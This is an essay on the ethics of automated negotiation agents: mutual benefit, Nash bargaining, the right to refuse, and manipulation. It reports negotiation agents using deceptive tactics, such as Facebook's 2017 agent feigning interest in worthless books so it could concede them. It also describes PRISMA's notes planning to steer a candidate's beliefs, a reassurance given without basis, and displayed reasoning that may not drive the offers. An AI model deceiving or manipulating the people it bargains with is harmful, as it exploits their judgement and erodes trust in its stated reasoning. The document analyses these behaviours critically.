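# Ethics of automated bargaining systems: mutual benefit, the right to refuse and manipulation

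## How bargaining works and what mutual benefit can mean

In automated negotiation, software called a negotiation agent makes some or all of the offers, responds to the other side's proposals and in some cases accepts them. Researchers have worked on these agents since the early 1980s. Most older agents that bargained with people used fixed menus of options, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can haggle in ordinary sentences. This makes it practical to have them negotiate real contracts, and it raises ethical questions about what an agent should aim for, who keeps the power to refuse a deal, and how far persuasion may go.

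An agent always bargains for a person or organisation, called its principal. The counterpart is whoever is on the other side, human or software. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use, and it may also be the principal. For example, a retailer that sets an agent to bargain with its suppliers is both. A marketplace that gives every customer an agent is only the deployer, because each agent bargains for a customer. An agent's mandate is the limits and instructions within which the principal lets it make commitments. Human negotiators have mandates too. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, an overview of the field's open problems by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, gives the example of a telephone company's helpdesk operator, who can offer a customer a new contract only within certain margins and has to refer anything doubtful to a superior.

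Negotiation agents are used in three arrangements. An agent may face a person, as in *PieArena*, where Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students bargain with a language model through a chat window over the price of a property or the terms of a job. An agent may represent a person who is absent, as when household appliances renegotiate an energy contract for the people who live with them, a use that Baarslag and colleagues expected to arrive soon. Both sides may also use agents, as in the experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which pair a language-model buyer with a language-model seller to settle the price of goods such as a kilogram of rice. These arrangements overlap, since an agent that faces a person also represents someone, but they put different people at risk. An agent may out-argue the person who bargains with it. A person whom an agent represents may never learn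 what it gave away, and when both sides use agents, this can happen to both people.

### What each side has without a deal

Whether a deal is good for someone depends on what that person would have without it. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, asks of any offer, "as compared to what?" The answer is the party's no-deal alternative, which negotiators usually call a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It might be another seller, a lawsuit, a strike, or making the thing oneself.

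Sebenius, who teaches negotiation at Harvard Business School, corrects some common mistakes about BATNAs in his article. People say that they "have no BATNA", but anyone who refuses a deal is left with some alternative, even if it is losing a job or going to prison. The alternative can also be part of the current talks. If delay favours one side, its best alternative may be to keep refusing the same counterpart's offers and wait. Sebenius also quotes the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who put the value of bringing in a rival bidder early at around 50 per cent and the value of better haggling at the end at 1 or 2 per cent. This is one practitioner's rough guess about one kind of deal, but it suggests why negotiators care so much about alternatives.

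A party's no-deal alternative sets its reservation value, the worst terms it would rationally accept. The bargaining range lies between the two sides' reservation values and consists of the terms that both prefer to no deal. Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a handout for MIT students, that this range can be negative, meaning that the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum. No settlement is then possible unless somebody's reservation value changes, and an agent has to be able to recognise this and leave. Before ranking any language model, Zhu and colleagues required it to walk away reliably from a negotiation with no acceptable deal.

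### A price and nothing else

Suppose someone is selling a bicycle, and a dealer has a standing offer to take it for $50. A buyer has found an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $80. The seller will accept no less than $50 and the buyer will pay no more than $80, so any price in between leaves both better off than if they didn't trade with each other.

At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 50 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*, so their gains add up to $30 whatever price they agree on. This total is the surplus, the gain that the deal creates over both parties' no-deal alternatives. At $65 each side gets $15 of it, while at $55 the seller gets $5 and the buyer gets $25.

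The bargain is therefore positive-sum compared with no deal, because it creates $30 of value, but the choice of price is zero-sum, because every dollar one side gains from a different price is a dollar the other loses. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded the mathematical theory of bargaining, defined a bargaining situation as one in which two people can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Both people want a deal, but they conflict because several deals would benefit them both and they prefer different ones.

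A deal can benefit both sides while giving one of them very little. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $50 for an item, and the buyer's only other choice is to pay $80 elsewhere. At a price of $79, the seller gains $29 and the buyer gains $1. The buyer is right to accept, and a company whose agent sold at that price could truthfully report that the transaction benefited both parties.

Splits like this matter more when one party bargains better than the other. Zhu and colleagues ran a property negotiation over price alone, in which an agent using GPT-5, one of OpenAI's frontier models at the time, played the buyer against students. It took 60.3 per cent of the surplus on average over 68 sessions, even though the students had just finished a course in negotiation. The same split on the bicycle would mean a price of about $61.90 instead of $65. That difference is modest on one sale,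 but it adds up for a firm that bargains thousands of times with the same software.

### Adding a second issue

Bargaining over a single price is the standard case of zero-sum bargaining because the parties divide a surplus whose size they cannot change. When they bargain over several issues, they may be able to change its size.

A client and a contractor, for example, might have to agree on a delivery date and a payment date. Points measure how much better off each would be than without a contract, and a point is worth the same amount of money to both. The client gains 60 points from early delivery and 20 from later payment. The contractor gains 60 points from payment up front and 20 from late delivery.

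The obvious compromise is to meet halfway on each issue. A halfway delivery date gives the client 30 and the contractor 10, and paying half up front gives the contractor 30 and the client 10, so each ends up with 40. If they trade instead, so that the client gets early delivery and the contractor gets payment up front, each ends up with 60.

| Deal | Client | Contractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
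| Late delivery, later payment | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Both issues split halfway | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Early delivery, payment up front | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Early delivery, half paid up front | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Early delivery, later payment | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The trade works because the two sides value the issues differently. Each gives up something worth 20 to itself and receives something worth 60. Joint-gain bargaining means looking for terms that enlarge the surplus in this way, whereas haggling over price only divides it. In Rowe's examples from the sale of a house, a seller who has no use for the curtains and lawn furniture can leave them to a buyer who would otherwise lose days replacing them, and a buyer with a flexible moving date can let the seller's family finish the school year. She thinks negotiators can add such elements to almost any negotiation. Baarslag and colleagues observe that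 future dealings can also supply them. Two neighbours who trade stored electricity can negotiate only the price today, but one of them can give way now in return for priority next week.

*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) collected over a thousand negotiations between people to help build automated negotiators. In each, two crowdworkers play neighbours at a campsite and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player is assigned a ranking of the three items and scores 5 points for each package of their first choice, 4 for their second and 3 for their third. If either player walks away, both get 5 points. In one dialogue, the first camper ranks water, then food, then firewood, and the second ranks food, then firewood, then water. The first camper mentions early on that fires don't matter much to their group, and the second eventually uses that remark to make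 an offer. They agree that the first camper will take three water and one food, and the second three firewood and two food. The deal gives the first camper 19 points and the second 22, whereas splitting every item equally would have given each 18.

Negotiators often assume that their counterpart wants the same things in the same order, which would leave nothing to trade. Psychologists call this fixed-pie bias. The remedy is to talk about priorities, but this is risky because a counterpart who knows what someone badly wants can demand more in return. Sebenius (1992), in *Negotiation Analysis*, treats this tension between creating value jointly and claiming it individually as inherent in negotiation.

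### What "mutual benefit" can mean

With both examples in view, the phrase "mutual benefit" comes apart into three claims of very different strength.

**Better than no deal.** A deal can be called mutually beneficial if each side prefers it to its no-deal alternative. Sebenius calls this a minimally necessary condition for an agreement that both can accept. Zhu and colleagues require a strict preference, because an indifferent party may as well walk away and avoid the effort and risk. The last row of the table fails that standard because it leaves the contractor exactly as well off as with no contract.

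Most competent agents meet this weak condition. Zhu and colleagues found that nearly all of their models always or almost always respected their no-deal alternatives, but one, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, did so in only 95 per cent of cases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on bargaining in supply chains, lists accepting a deal worse than no deal as one way an agent can destroy value for the firm that uses it. The more important problem is that the condition allows both $51 and $79, so a weaker party may accept a deal that almost anybody would call unfair.

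Economists call a deal Pareto efficient if no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Splitting the difference on delivery and payment fails this test because the trade gives each side 20 points more. It fails even though the split is equal and both sides prefer it to no deal.

Efficiency has little to do with fairness, however. In the bicycle sale, every price from $50 to $80 is efficient, even $79, because any change would leave the buyer or the seller worse off. In the table, early delivery with half the money up front is efficient, although it gives one side 70 and the other 30. An efficient deal also need not have the largest total. The campers' deal was efficient because no other division of the nine packages would have given either camper more without giving the other less. Yet moving the last food package to the second camper would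 have raised the total from 41 points to 42, split 15 to 27. The extra point might be worth having if the campers could pay each other, but without payments the first camper has good reason to object.

Agents can reach agreement in nearly every negotiation and still make inefficient deals. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 160 negotiations between language-model agents over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, which makes 3,125 possible packages, few enough to compute exactly which were efficient. The agents agreed in 96.2 per cent of the negotiations, but only 0.7 per cent of their deals were efficient, and on average they left 20.5 per cent of the attainable joint value unclaimed. Finding an exactly efficient package among so many is difficult, so the unclaimed value is probably the more informative figure.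 But on one of the five issues both sides wanted the same outcome, and they missed it in 76.6 per cent of deals, about as often as if the package had been drawn at random from those both sides would accept.

Li and colleagues traced part of the failure to something like the fixed-pie bias. They gave a model a finished transcript and a private table of its own preferences, then asked what one of the negotiators cared about most. The model's answers leaned towards its own preferences. For the same transcript, it answered correctly 66.6 per cent of the time when its table matched that negotiator's and 51.6 per cent when its table was the reverse. Since the agents were polite and nearly always reached a deal, nobody reading the conversations would have seen that anything was missing.

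Li and colleagues tested two families of models in synthetic scenarios, and their result does not hold for every agent. When Zhu and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5 agents negotiate a job offer, the agents captured 96 per cent of the available surplus, against 87.4 per cent for 23 pairs of business students. Pairs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80 per cent, and 90.3 per cent with added modules for tracking the counterpart's preferences and planning each round. The shortfall therefore depends on the model and the software around it. Li and colleagues' results are still a warning about measurement, because a high rate of agreement is evidence that deals beat no deal but is almost no help in judging whether better deals were available.

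**A fair division.** The strongest claim is that the parties have shared the surplus fairly, and for this one needs a rule. The best-known comes from Nash. He imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences fully, and asked what deal they should expect to reach. He required three things of the answer:

- No other available deal is better for both.
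- If the situation is symmetric, so that swapping the two people changes nothing, they gain equally.
- If they would choose some deal from a large set of possibilities, they would still choose it after losing some of the possibilities they had passed over.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all three: pick the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal.

The proof starts from the fact that the units for measuring a person's satisfaction are arbitrary. One can rescale them so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1, and since Nash counts lotteries as available deals, (1, 1) would not have the largest product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric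 set with (1, 1) on its outer edge. In that larger set, the first two requirements leave (1, 1) as the only candidate. By the third, it is still the answer in the original set.

For the bicycle, the product is (*p* − 50) × (80 − *p*). At $65 it is 15 × 15 = 225, and at $79 it is 29 × 1 = 29. The product equals 225 − (*p* − 65)², so it is largest at $65 and falls equally in both directions. For the delivery contract, splitting both issues scores 40 × 40 = 1,600, the 70–30 deal scores 2,100 and the full trade scores 3,600. The product rule therefore favours both larger and more even gains, which neither of the weaker meanings does.

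Nash showed that his bargaining solution gives each side the same profit in the special case where money can change hands and serves as the measure of satisfaction. In his example without money, two people barter a book, a ball, a pen and other small objects, and the solution gives one of them a gain of 12 and the other a gain of 5. He did not regard this as lopsided, because the two people's satisfaction is not measured on a common scale.

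I would argue, for concrete reasons, that the rule should have less authority than the neat proof suggests.

The rule takes as given what each side would get without a deal. If the dealer withdraws his offer and the seller can get only $20 by selling the bicycle for scrap, the bargaining range becomes $20 to $80 and the "fair" price drops from $65 to $50, though the bicycle is the same and the buyer is no worse off. Someone who thinks that desperation should not lower a fair price will reject the rule.

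The Nash solution also assumes equal skill and full knowledge, and a person who bargains with software may have neither. Incomplete knowledge can cause disagreement even between honest and equally skilled parties. Suppose a buyer would pay at most $80 and a seller would accept no less than $50. If the buyer believes the seller's minimum is $40, the buyer will calculate a midpoint of $60. If the seller believes the buyer's maximum is $90, the seller will calculate a midpoint of $70. Each can sincerely propose a fair split and think the other greedy. For this reason, *Used Car Salesbots?* distinguishes the true Nash solution, which an observer can compute from both reservation prices, from an expected one, which depends on each agent's belief about the other's reservation price.

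Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which is not Nash's. The disagreement is wider outside mathematics. Baarslag and colleagues note that people may want to divide things equally, by merit and effort, or by need, and that negotiations often turn into disputes about which of these principles applies. A designer who programs an agent to be fair has to decide which one it should follow.

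Even a principal who cares only about profit has some reason to think about fairness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate the best offer from probabilities. The people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. The Bayesian agents maximised surplus but often had their offers rejected, which could cost a principal money where the parties meet again or reputation matters.

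### Three questions to ask of any automated bargain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* evaluates an agent by how well it serves its principal's economic interest. An agent that sells the bicycle at $79 does very well by that standard but badly by the Nash product. An agent that trades early delivery for payment up front does well by both. The choice of standard therefore matters most when the surplus is fixed, or when the parties have already found the good trades and only have to divide the gains.

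Sebenius distinguishes between a tactical no meant to draw a better offer, a no meant to gain time to improve one's alternatives, and a final no. The value of a final no to the counterpart depends on their alternative to a deal. A principal whose agent can accept offers on its own can refuse only if the mandate limits what the agent can accept or the principal can confirm the deal before it becomes binding.

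Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and one has to look for it in the conversation because the terms of the deal will not reveal it. Suppose the seller's agent gets $79 by claiming that somebody else has offered $78. The seller gains $29 and the buyer gains $1 whether the claim is true or false, so the product of their gains is also the same. A buyer's agent could even use a lie to bring the price down from $79 to $65, and the result would satisfy Nash's rule exactly.

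## PRISMA and the 2026 guidelines for negotiation agents

A designer who wants people to stay free to refuse a deal, and to be persuaded honestly, has to specify how the agent should behave while it bargains. *PRISMA* (Kajare, Priya and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more demanding attempts to do this. It describes a chat system that reads a person's emotions and chooses its bargaining tactics to suit them.

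PRISMA's ethics statement contains four promises. The system is "explicitly optimized for collaborative, non–zero-sum outcomes", so it looks for agreements that benefit both sides. Users can decline any proposal that doesn't meet their needs. The system "must not pressure, coerce, or manipulate". It also displays its reasoning so that people can see why it chose a particular tactic.

In PRISMA's job-interview version, the agent plays the employer and the user is the candidate. The user is therefore the agent's counterpart, so the promises protect the person the agent is trying to persuade.

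### From a mood to a counteroffer

Before each reply, PRISMA writes a chain of seven notes. Kajare and colleagues adapted the chain from a psychological test that divides emotional intelligence into perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotion. They print the notes for one moment in a job negotiation, when a candidate who had asked for 90,000 says that they are concerned about a salary of only 60,000:

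1. **Emotion:** the candidate feels concerned and mildly disappointed.
2. **Trigger:** the candidate has heard that the base salary is 60,000.
3. **Assessment:** the candidate thinks the offer may undervalue their abilities and fall short of their financial needs.
4. **Change of perspective:** get the candidate to consider bonuses and promotion as well as base salary.
5. **Change of belief:** replace the thought that 60,000 is simply too low with the thought that 60,000 plus bonuses could come close to what they wanted.
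6. **Strategy:** positive framing, which means shifting emphasis from possible losses to achievable gains.
7. **Reason for the strategy:** acknowledge the worry while redirecting attention towards the gains.

The agent then replies that it understands the concern, keeps the base at 60,000 and offers performance bonuses tied to promotion milestones. Positive framing is one of its twelve strategies, which also include active listening, complimenting constructive behaviour and offering concrete guarantees.

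### Training by resemblance

To teach a model this routine, Kajare and colleagues needed many annotated negotiations. They started from two existing collections of dialogues, including *CaSiNo*, and had ChatGPT summarise the situations and invent new ones. Annotators wrote ten sample dialogues for each setting by playing the two roles. ChatGPT then used these samples to generate 840 job negotiations and 1,648 negotiations over camping supplies. Three annotators with doctorates in linguistics rated every dialogue from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including fairness, and the team kept only those that scored at least 3 on every criterion.

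The team first trained LLaMA-2-7b, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, to imitate the notes and replies. They then repeated a two-part loop three times.

In the first part, the model read a dialogue that came with a reference reply but no notes. It wrote five alternative chains of notes, each leading to a different reply. A program then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each reply resembled the reference. This method compares numerical representations of two texts and gives identical ones a score of 1. Notes counted as preferred if their reply scored above 0.8 and as rejected if it scored below 0.4. The program dropped those in between as ambiguous.

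The team fed these pairs into direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model by minimising a loss. Averaged over the pairs, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π′(r⁺|c) / π(r⁺|c) ) − log( π′(r⁻|c) / π(r⁻|c) ) ] )

Here *c* is the dialogue so far, r⁺ the preferred notes and r⁻ the rejected ones. π and π′ are the model before and after the update, and each assigns a probability to the notes. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far π′ may drift from π. The loss falls when the update raises the probability of the preferred notes relative to the rejected ones.

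In the second part, the updated model generated three new chains for each dialogue. The team kept those whose replies scored above 0.8, added them to the training data and trained the original LLaMA model again on the larger set. They stopped after three rounds because a fourth made the results worse.

Kajare and colleagues compared PRISMA with ten alternatives, the strongest of which was a model trained on the same preference pairs by reinforcement learning. In job negotiations, PRISMA scored 0.842 for reading emotions appropriately, compared with 0.814 for that model, and 0.823 for replies that matched the intended strategy, compared with 0.798. The other automatic measures concerned the text itself, such as its variety, length and overlap with the reference replies.

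Three evaluators also held 25 conversations each and rated them from 1 to 5. PRISMA averaged 4.30 for outcome fairness in job negotiations, against 4.12 for the strongest alternative, and 4.45 against 4.24 in camping negotiations. It led by similar margins on "bargaining efficacy", the ability to bargain or present incentives to influence the counterpart's decisions. An agent could raise that score through better offers or more effective pressure, so it is an awkward measure for a system meant to avoid pressure.

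### Whether the training rewards mutual benefit

The loss above has no term for what either side gains. Suppose the reference reply offers 60,000 plus bonuses. A reply that offered 75,000 in different words could be rejected, while one that repeated the reference but left out the bonuses might pass. The training rewards resemblance to the reference, so any concern for the counterpart has to come from the dialogues the model imitates.

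Some of PRISMA's emphasis on mutual benefit does come from the sample dialogues. The writers were instructed to ask about the other side's priorities, look for trade-offs and balance self-interest with fairness. The linguists rated fairness by whether the outcome was balanced and good for both sides. PRISMA therefore imitates negotiations that experts considered fair. This may well make it more accommodating, but it does not show that the developers optimised it for joint gains.

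It also makes the result depend on how fair a deal looks to someone reading the conversation. In the printed job negotiation, the candidate asks for a salary of 90,000, a company car, a 20 per cent pension and fast promotion. He or she settles for a base of 60,000, the car, phased promotion and unspecified bonuses, and the agent's final summary of the package leaves out the pension. The fairness rating is 5 out of 5. The reinforcement-learning model also offers 60,000 in its version, but bluntly tells the candidate to accept it, and its fairness rating is 3.

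PRISMA's deal is probably the better one, since it confirms the car and adds some bonuses. We can't tell how much better, because the bonuses have no amounts and neither side has a stated reservation value. If the employer would have paid 85,000, it kept much of the surplus while leaving the candidate feeling respected. A points system like *CaSiNo*'s, with private values for both sides, would have let the team calculate each party's gain. Kajare and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures are no substitute for outcomes that matter to users, and call for controlled user studies.

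### Whether anyone can say no

Anyone in a chat can type "no", so in one sense users can always decline. The promise that they can decline means more if the agent also stops pressing once a person has clearly refused. Kajare and colleagues did not measure what the agent did after a refusal, or the share of conversations that ended without a deal.

The way they chose data may even have worked against the promise. The fairness rating favours balanced outcomes that benefit both sides, so it would tend to remove negotiations that end without a deal. The model may therefore have been trained on few examples of an agent letting someone leave, and none of its twelve strategies is specifically for ending talks. When the candidate in the sample conversation objects to extra working hours and later to the salary, the agent acknowledges the feeling each time and makes another proposal. This is normal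 bargaining with someone who still wants the job, but it would put pressure on someone who wants to stop, even if the wording were kind.

### What the displayed reasoning explains

The notes about the 60,000 salary explain why the agent talked about bonuses, but not why the figure was 60,000. They mention no budget, employer's limit or going rate for project managers. The second note is also odd because it describes the candidate reacting to news of a 60,000 salary, but the candidate is the first to mention that figure in the printed conversation.

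Some evidence suggests that the notes influence the replies. By design, the model writes its reply from the conversation and the strategy it has chosen. When Kajare and colleagues removed the strategy and its justification from the notes, the score for matching the intended strategy fell from 0.823 to 0.741 in job negotiations. However, this is evidence only about averages. The preference training judged each chain of notes by the reply it led to, so notes that misread a person's mood could still count as preferred if the reply was close to the reference. The linguists who checked the notes assessed whether they were well formed, complete and useful, not whether they caused the offers. Kajare and colleagues don't report a more direct test, such as changing one note from "disappointed" to "confident" while keeping the conversation the same and seeing whether the offer changes.

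Even imperfect notes could be valuable to the candidate. The fourth and fifth notes are a plan to stop the candidate from thinking that 60,000 is too low. A candidate who read them would know to ask how large the bonuses are. An employer might prefer to hide the notes for that reason, so this promise depends heavily on the deployer.

PRISMA's camping negotiation is more troubling. The user, who has a metabolic condition and needs a lot of food, is negotiating over supplies for a night in the desert. At one stage the user has all three packages of food and one of firewood, while the agent has all three of water and two of firewood. The agent says that "everyone's essential needs are covered". When the user worries about the cold, it says that it senses their fear and assures them that they will be warm enough. It has no evident basis for this assurance, and it doesn't change the terms. The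 user then suggests a more balanced split and gets a second package of firewood, so acting on the worry served the user's interests. The promise not to manipulate should rule out soothing someone into ignoring a worry like that.

### Shorter statements in earlier papers

PRISMA warrants this scrutiny because its authors made specific claims about how it behaves, whereas earlier papers on negotiation agents mostly gave advice about future use. In the *CaSiNo* paper (2021), Chawla and colleagues worried that ethical problems in human bargaining might carry over to systems trained on it. They recommended following the standard guidelines for conversational assistants, with ethical principles in place before deployment and regular updates afterwards. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021) raises the same worry about training data. It aimed to help agents predict how satisfied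 people are and how much they like the agent, since agents will need to cultivate both to bargain with the same people again. An agent could increase satisfaction by offering better terms or by flattering people more effectively, and PRISMA faces the same difficulty.

Later statements are often just as brief. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) lists manipulation, misuse, bias and discrimination as concerns that developers must address. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests language models as buyers and sellers. Its answers to a conference checklist state that the work used synthetic tasks and no human subjects, and list hostile agents exploiting contracts as a possible harm. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports misaligned behaviour by agents in simulated negotiations and calls for ways to detect it before deployment.

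Statements like these are modest and accurately describe what the researchers did, but a deployer could follow most of them without learning whether the agent should seek joint gains or how it should treat a refusal.

### What selfish and fair agents achieved

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also has a short ethics section, but its experiment bears directly on PRISMA's first two promises. The researchers varied what an agent was rewarded for and measured what people got from it.

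They used a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In the standard training method, which researchers at Facebook applied to this game in 2017, a model first learns to imitate human negotiators. A copy of it then practises against the imitator and is rewarded for its own points. About 80 per cent of the human dialogues ended in a deal, so the imitator learned to agree to almost anything. In one practice game it accepted two books that were worthless to it and gave the other side everything else. An agent trained against such a partner can score well without learning to compromise.

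Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a "fair" reward, adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which equals the agent's own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two scores. An 8-to-0 win is worth 8 under the selfish reward but only 2 under the fair one. The second was to replace the imitator as practice partner with an agent that had itself trained with a selfish or a fair reward. If a practice conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got zero. The combinations produced six agents, and nearly 100 people recruited online bargained with each.

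| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |

The six agents did not differ significantly in the points they earned. When they reached a deal, the selfish agents averaged more points than the fair ones, 6.79 against 6.28, but they lost that advantage because people walked away from them more often. People's own scores did differ, averaging 5.73 points against fair agents and 5.16 against selfish ones. People also liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with them.

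The exception is the selfish agent that practised against another selfish agent. Its human partners averaged 6.18 points, the highest in the table, although their lead over the partners of the best fair agent is well within the margin of error. In one conversation, the agent detected that the person cared only about the single book and proposed a deal worth 7 points to itself and 10 to the person. The fair reward would have discouraged that deal, because once the agent has fewer points than its partner, each extra point for the partner lowers the reward. The deal would have earned 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, less than the 5 for an even split of 5 points each, even though the even split is worse for both.

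Chawla and colleagues compare their result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which self-interest leads people to benefit others. The comparison holds only if the other party can refuse. The selfish agent learned to make concessions because its practice partner was stubborn and it lost everything if a negotiation failed. Agents with the same reward that practised against softer partners gave people much less. A supplier with one large customer, or a tenant who has to move this week, may not be able to refuse without serious hardship, and an agent trained with such people in mind would have much less reason to concede.

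When Chawla and colleagues made the agents play one another, the two selfish agents that had practised against softer partners tended to exploit the fair ones. Something similar could happen in commerce. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports that most designers of negotiation agents claim to promote gains for all parties, and that this could invite others to build agents that exploit cooperative ones. A principal whose agent is fair to everybody may therefore lose out when the other side's agent is not.

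These results matter for PRISMA because they show that an agent's declared aim does not reliably predict how it treats people. Agents trained with the same selfish reward produced both the best average score for the human side and the two worst, depending on who they had practised with. The team could distinguish these agents because it counted both sides' points and the failed talks, which the evaluation of PRISMA did not do.

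*Be Selfish, But Wisely* also recommends in its ethics section that developers disclose an agent's key design objectives, along with its identity, capabilities, training data and known faults. PRISMA's ethics section has no such recommendation. A job candidate would benefit from knowing that the agent's reward depends only on the employer's result, and this disclosure would be much easier to check than a promise never to manipulate.

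### The 2026 guidelines and subliminal influence

The second statement, *Ethical guidelines for designing, developing, and deploying AI negotiation agents* (Smolinski, Smolinski, Kesting and Kröcher, 2026), was published in *Group Decision and Negotiation* and is meant for the field as a whole. Designing, developing and deploying an agent are often done by different people. In a system like PRISMA, a designer decides whether the reward includes the counterpart's gain, a developer decides which dialogues to train on and whether to test refusals, and a deployer decides whether a job candidate ever sees the notes. A rule that the agent must respect people's autonomy gives none of them a definite task unless someone divides it into duties for each role.

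Sources differ on how binding a commitment to mutual benefit should be. AI meets Negotiation Expertise's podcast episode *Programming AI Agent Values*, with Remi Smolinski, treats the choice between extracting maximum value and seeking fair outcomes as a philosophical one for the organisation that deploys the agent. The episode's notes say purchasing departments should match their strategy to the kind of supplier. On that view, mutual benefit is one of several policies a company may choose, whereas the ethics statement for PRISMA treats it as a standard. Companies are still working on such rules. In October 2026, NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic was consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests.

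The published objection to the guidelines concerns their psychology. In August 2026 Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, published *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* The post disputes a central concern in the article, that agents could exploit people through subliminal or unconscious influence. Smolinski and colleagues suggest that AI could use unconscious priming far more precisely than humans can, exposing people to a cue that affects their later behaviour without their realising it.

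The article cites a famous 1996 experiment in which John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after being exposed to words associated with old age. In 2012 Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect with a larger sample and automated timing. The article also cites an older meta-analysis of subliminal advertising, which found a correlation of 0.059 with consumers' choices. The advertising would therefore account for about a third of one per cent of the variation in choices (0.059 squared). Some later studies found effects under restrictive conditions, but according to the article these are not robust either.

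Replication Index concludes that the ethical concern is legitimate but that ordinary persuasion is the more likely danger. An agent can learn which arguments appeal to a particular person, then openly flatter them, create urgency or leave things out. The post presents this as plausible but cites no experiment in which an agent bargained this way, so its criticism of the priming evidence is stronger than its ranking of the dangers.

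A rule against subliminal influence could easily be justified even if subliminal techniques don't work. Trying to get round someone's judgement is wrong even when the attempt is likely to fail, and an honest company loses nothing by giving up a technique that doesn't work. Evidence about whether these techniques work matters much more for deciding what to test. A company that searched its agent's messages for hidden cues would find none in PRISMA's salary offer or in its assurances about the cold night.

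The weak evidence for priming also matters for how the guidelines define manipulation. If manipulation means influencing people without their awareness, that evidence leaves little for the rule to forbid, and the rule may miss flattery or false urgency that a person can read on the screen. Defining manipulation as exploiting someone's judgement would cover those tactics whether or not priming works, but this definition is harder to apply because plenty of honest persuasion also appeals to people's feelings. The job candidate could read the whole salary offer but, without the notes, could not know that the agent had worded it to draw their attention away from the salary.

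## Facebook's 2017 negotiators and the question of lying

A team at Facebook and Georgia Tech created the game of books, hats and balls that Chawla and colleagues used to compare selfish and fair agents. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used the game to train agents to bargain in free-form English from examples, without hand-written rules. They also reported that some of the agents had "learnt to deceive" without being designed to, and this remark drew ethicists into the subject.

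The team paid crowdworkers to hold 5,808 negotiations over five to seven items, valued so that the two players could not both score the full 10 points. After ten turns, either player could end the talks. The team then trained a neural network to predict these conversations word by word. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily.

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making the agent bargain harder. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practiced against the imitator, a method Chawla and colleagues later modified. They kept the imitator fixed during the 4,086 practice conversations because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. The other was planning. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best average score.

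| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points | Talks ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both methods | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that used both methods outscored the people it faced, but it earned no more than the plain imitator because so many of its talks failed. When it did reach a deal, it scored 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. People often chose to leave with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. They also thought this opponent was human, because the researchers had told them so.

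### A concession that costs nothing

In one of the conversations, the agent and a person divide four books, two hats and a ball. The agent values the hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. The person values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The agent first offers the person the ball and asks for everything else. When the person refuses, it says that it needs the hats and the person can have the rest. The person agrees, so the agent scores 10 and the person 6.

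If the agent had asked for only the hats at the start, the person might have asked for one of them, and that deal would have given the agent 5 points and the person 8. By claiming the books first, the agent had something to give up. The person could feel that they had won four books, although the agent had never wanted them. If the tactic caused the difference between these two deals, the agent gained 5 points from it and the person lost 2. Lewis and colleagues did not replay the conversation with a candid opening, so we can't be sure the tactic caused the difference.

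The program could produce deceptive messages without any part of it aiming at deception. The crowdworkers were mostly honest, so the model trained to imitate them was unlikely to produce a deceptive message, but the planner would still choose one if the simulated conversations after it ended well. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a skill that requires guessing what someone else believes, but their example could also reflect a simpler learned habit of asking for a lot and then conceding some of it.

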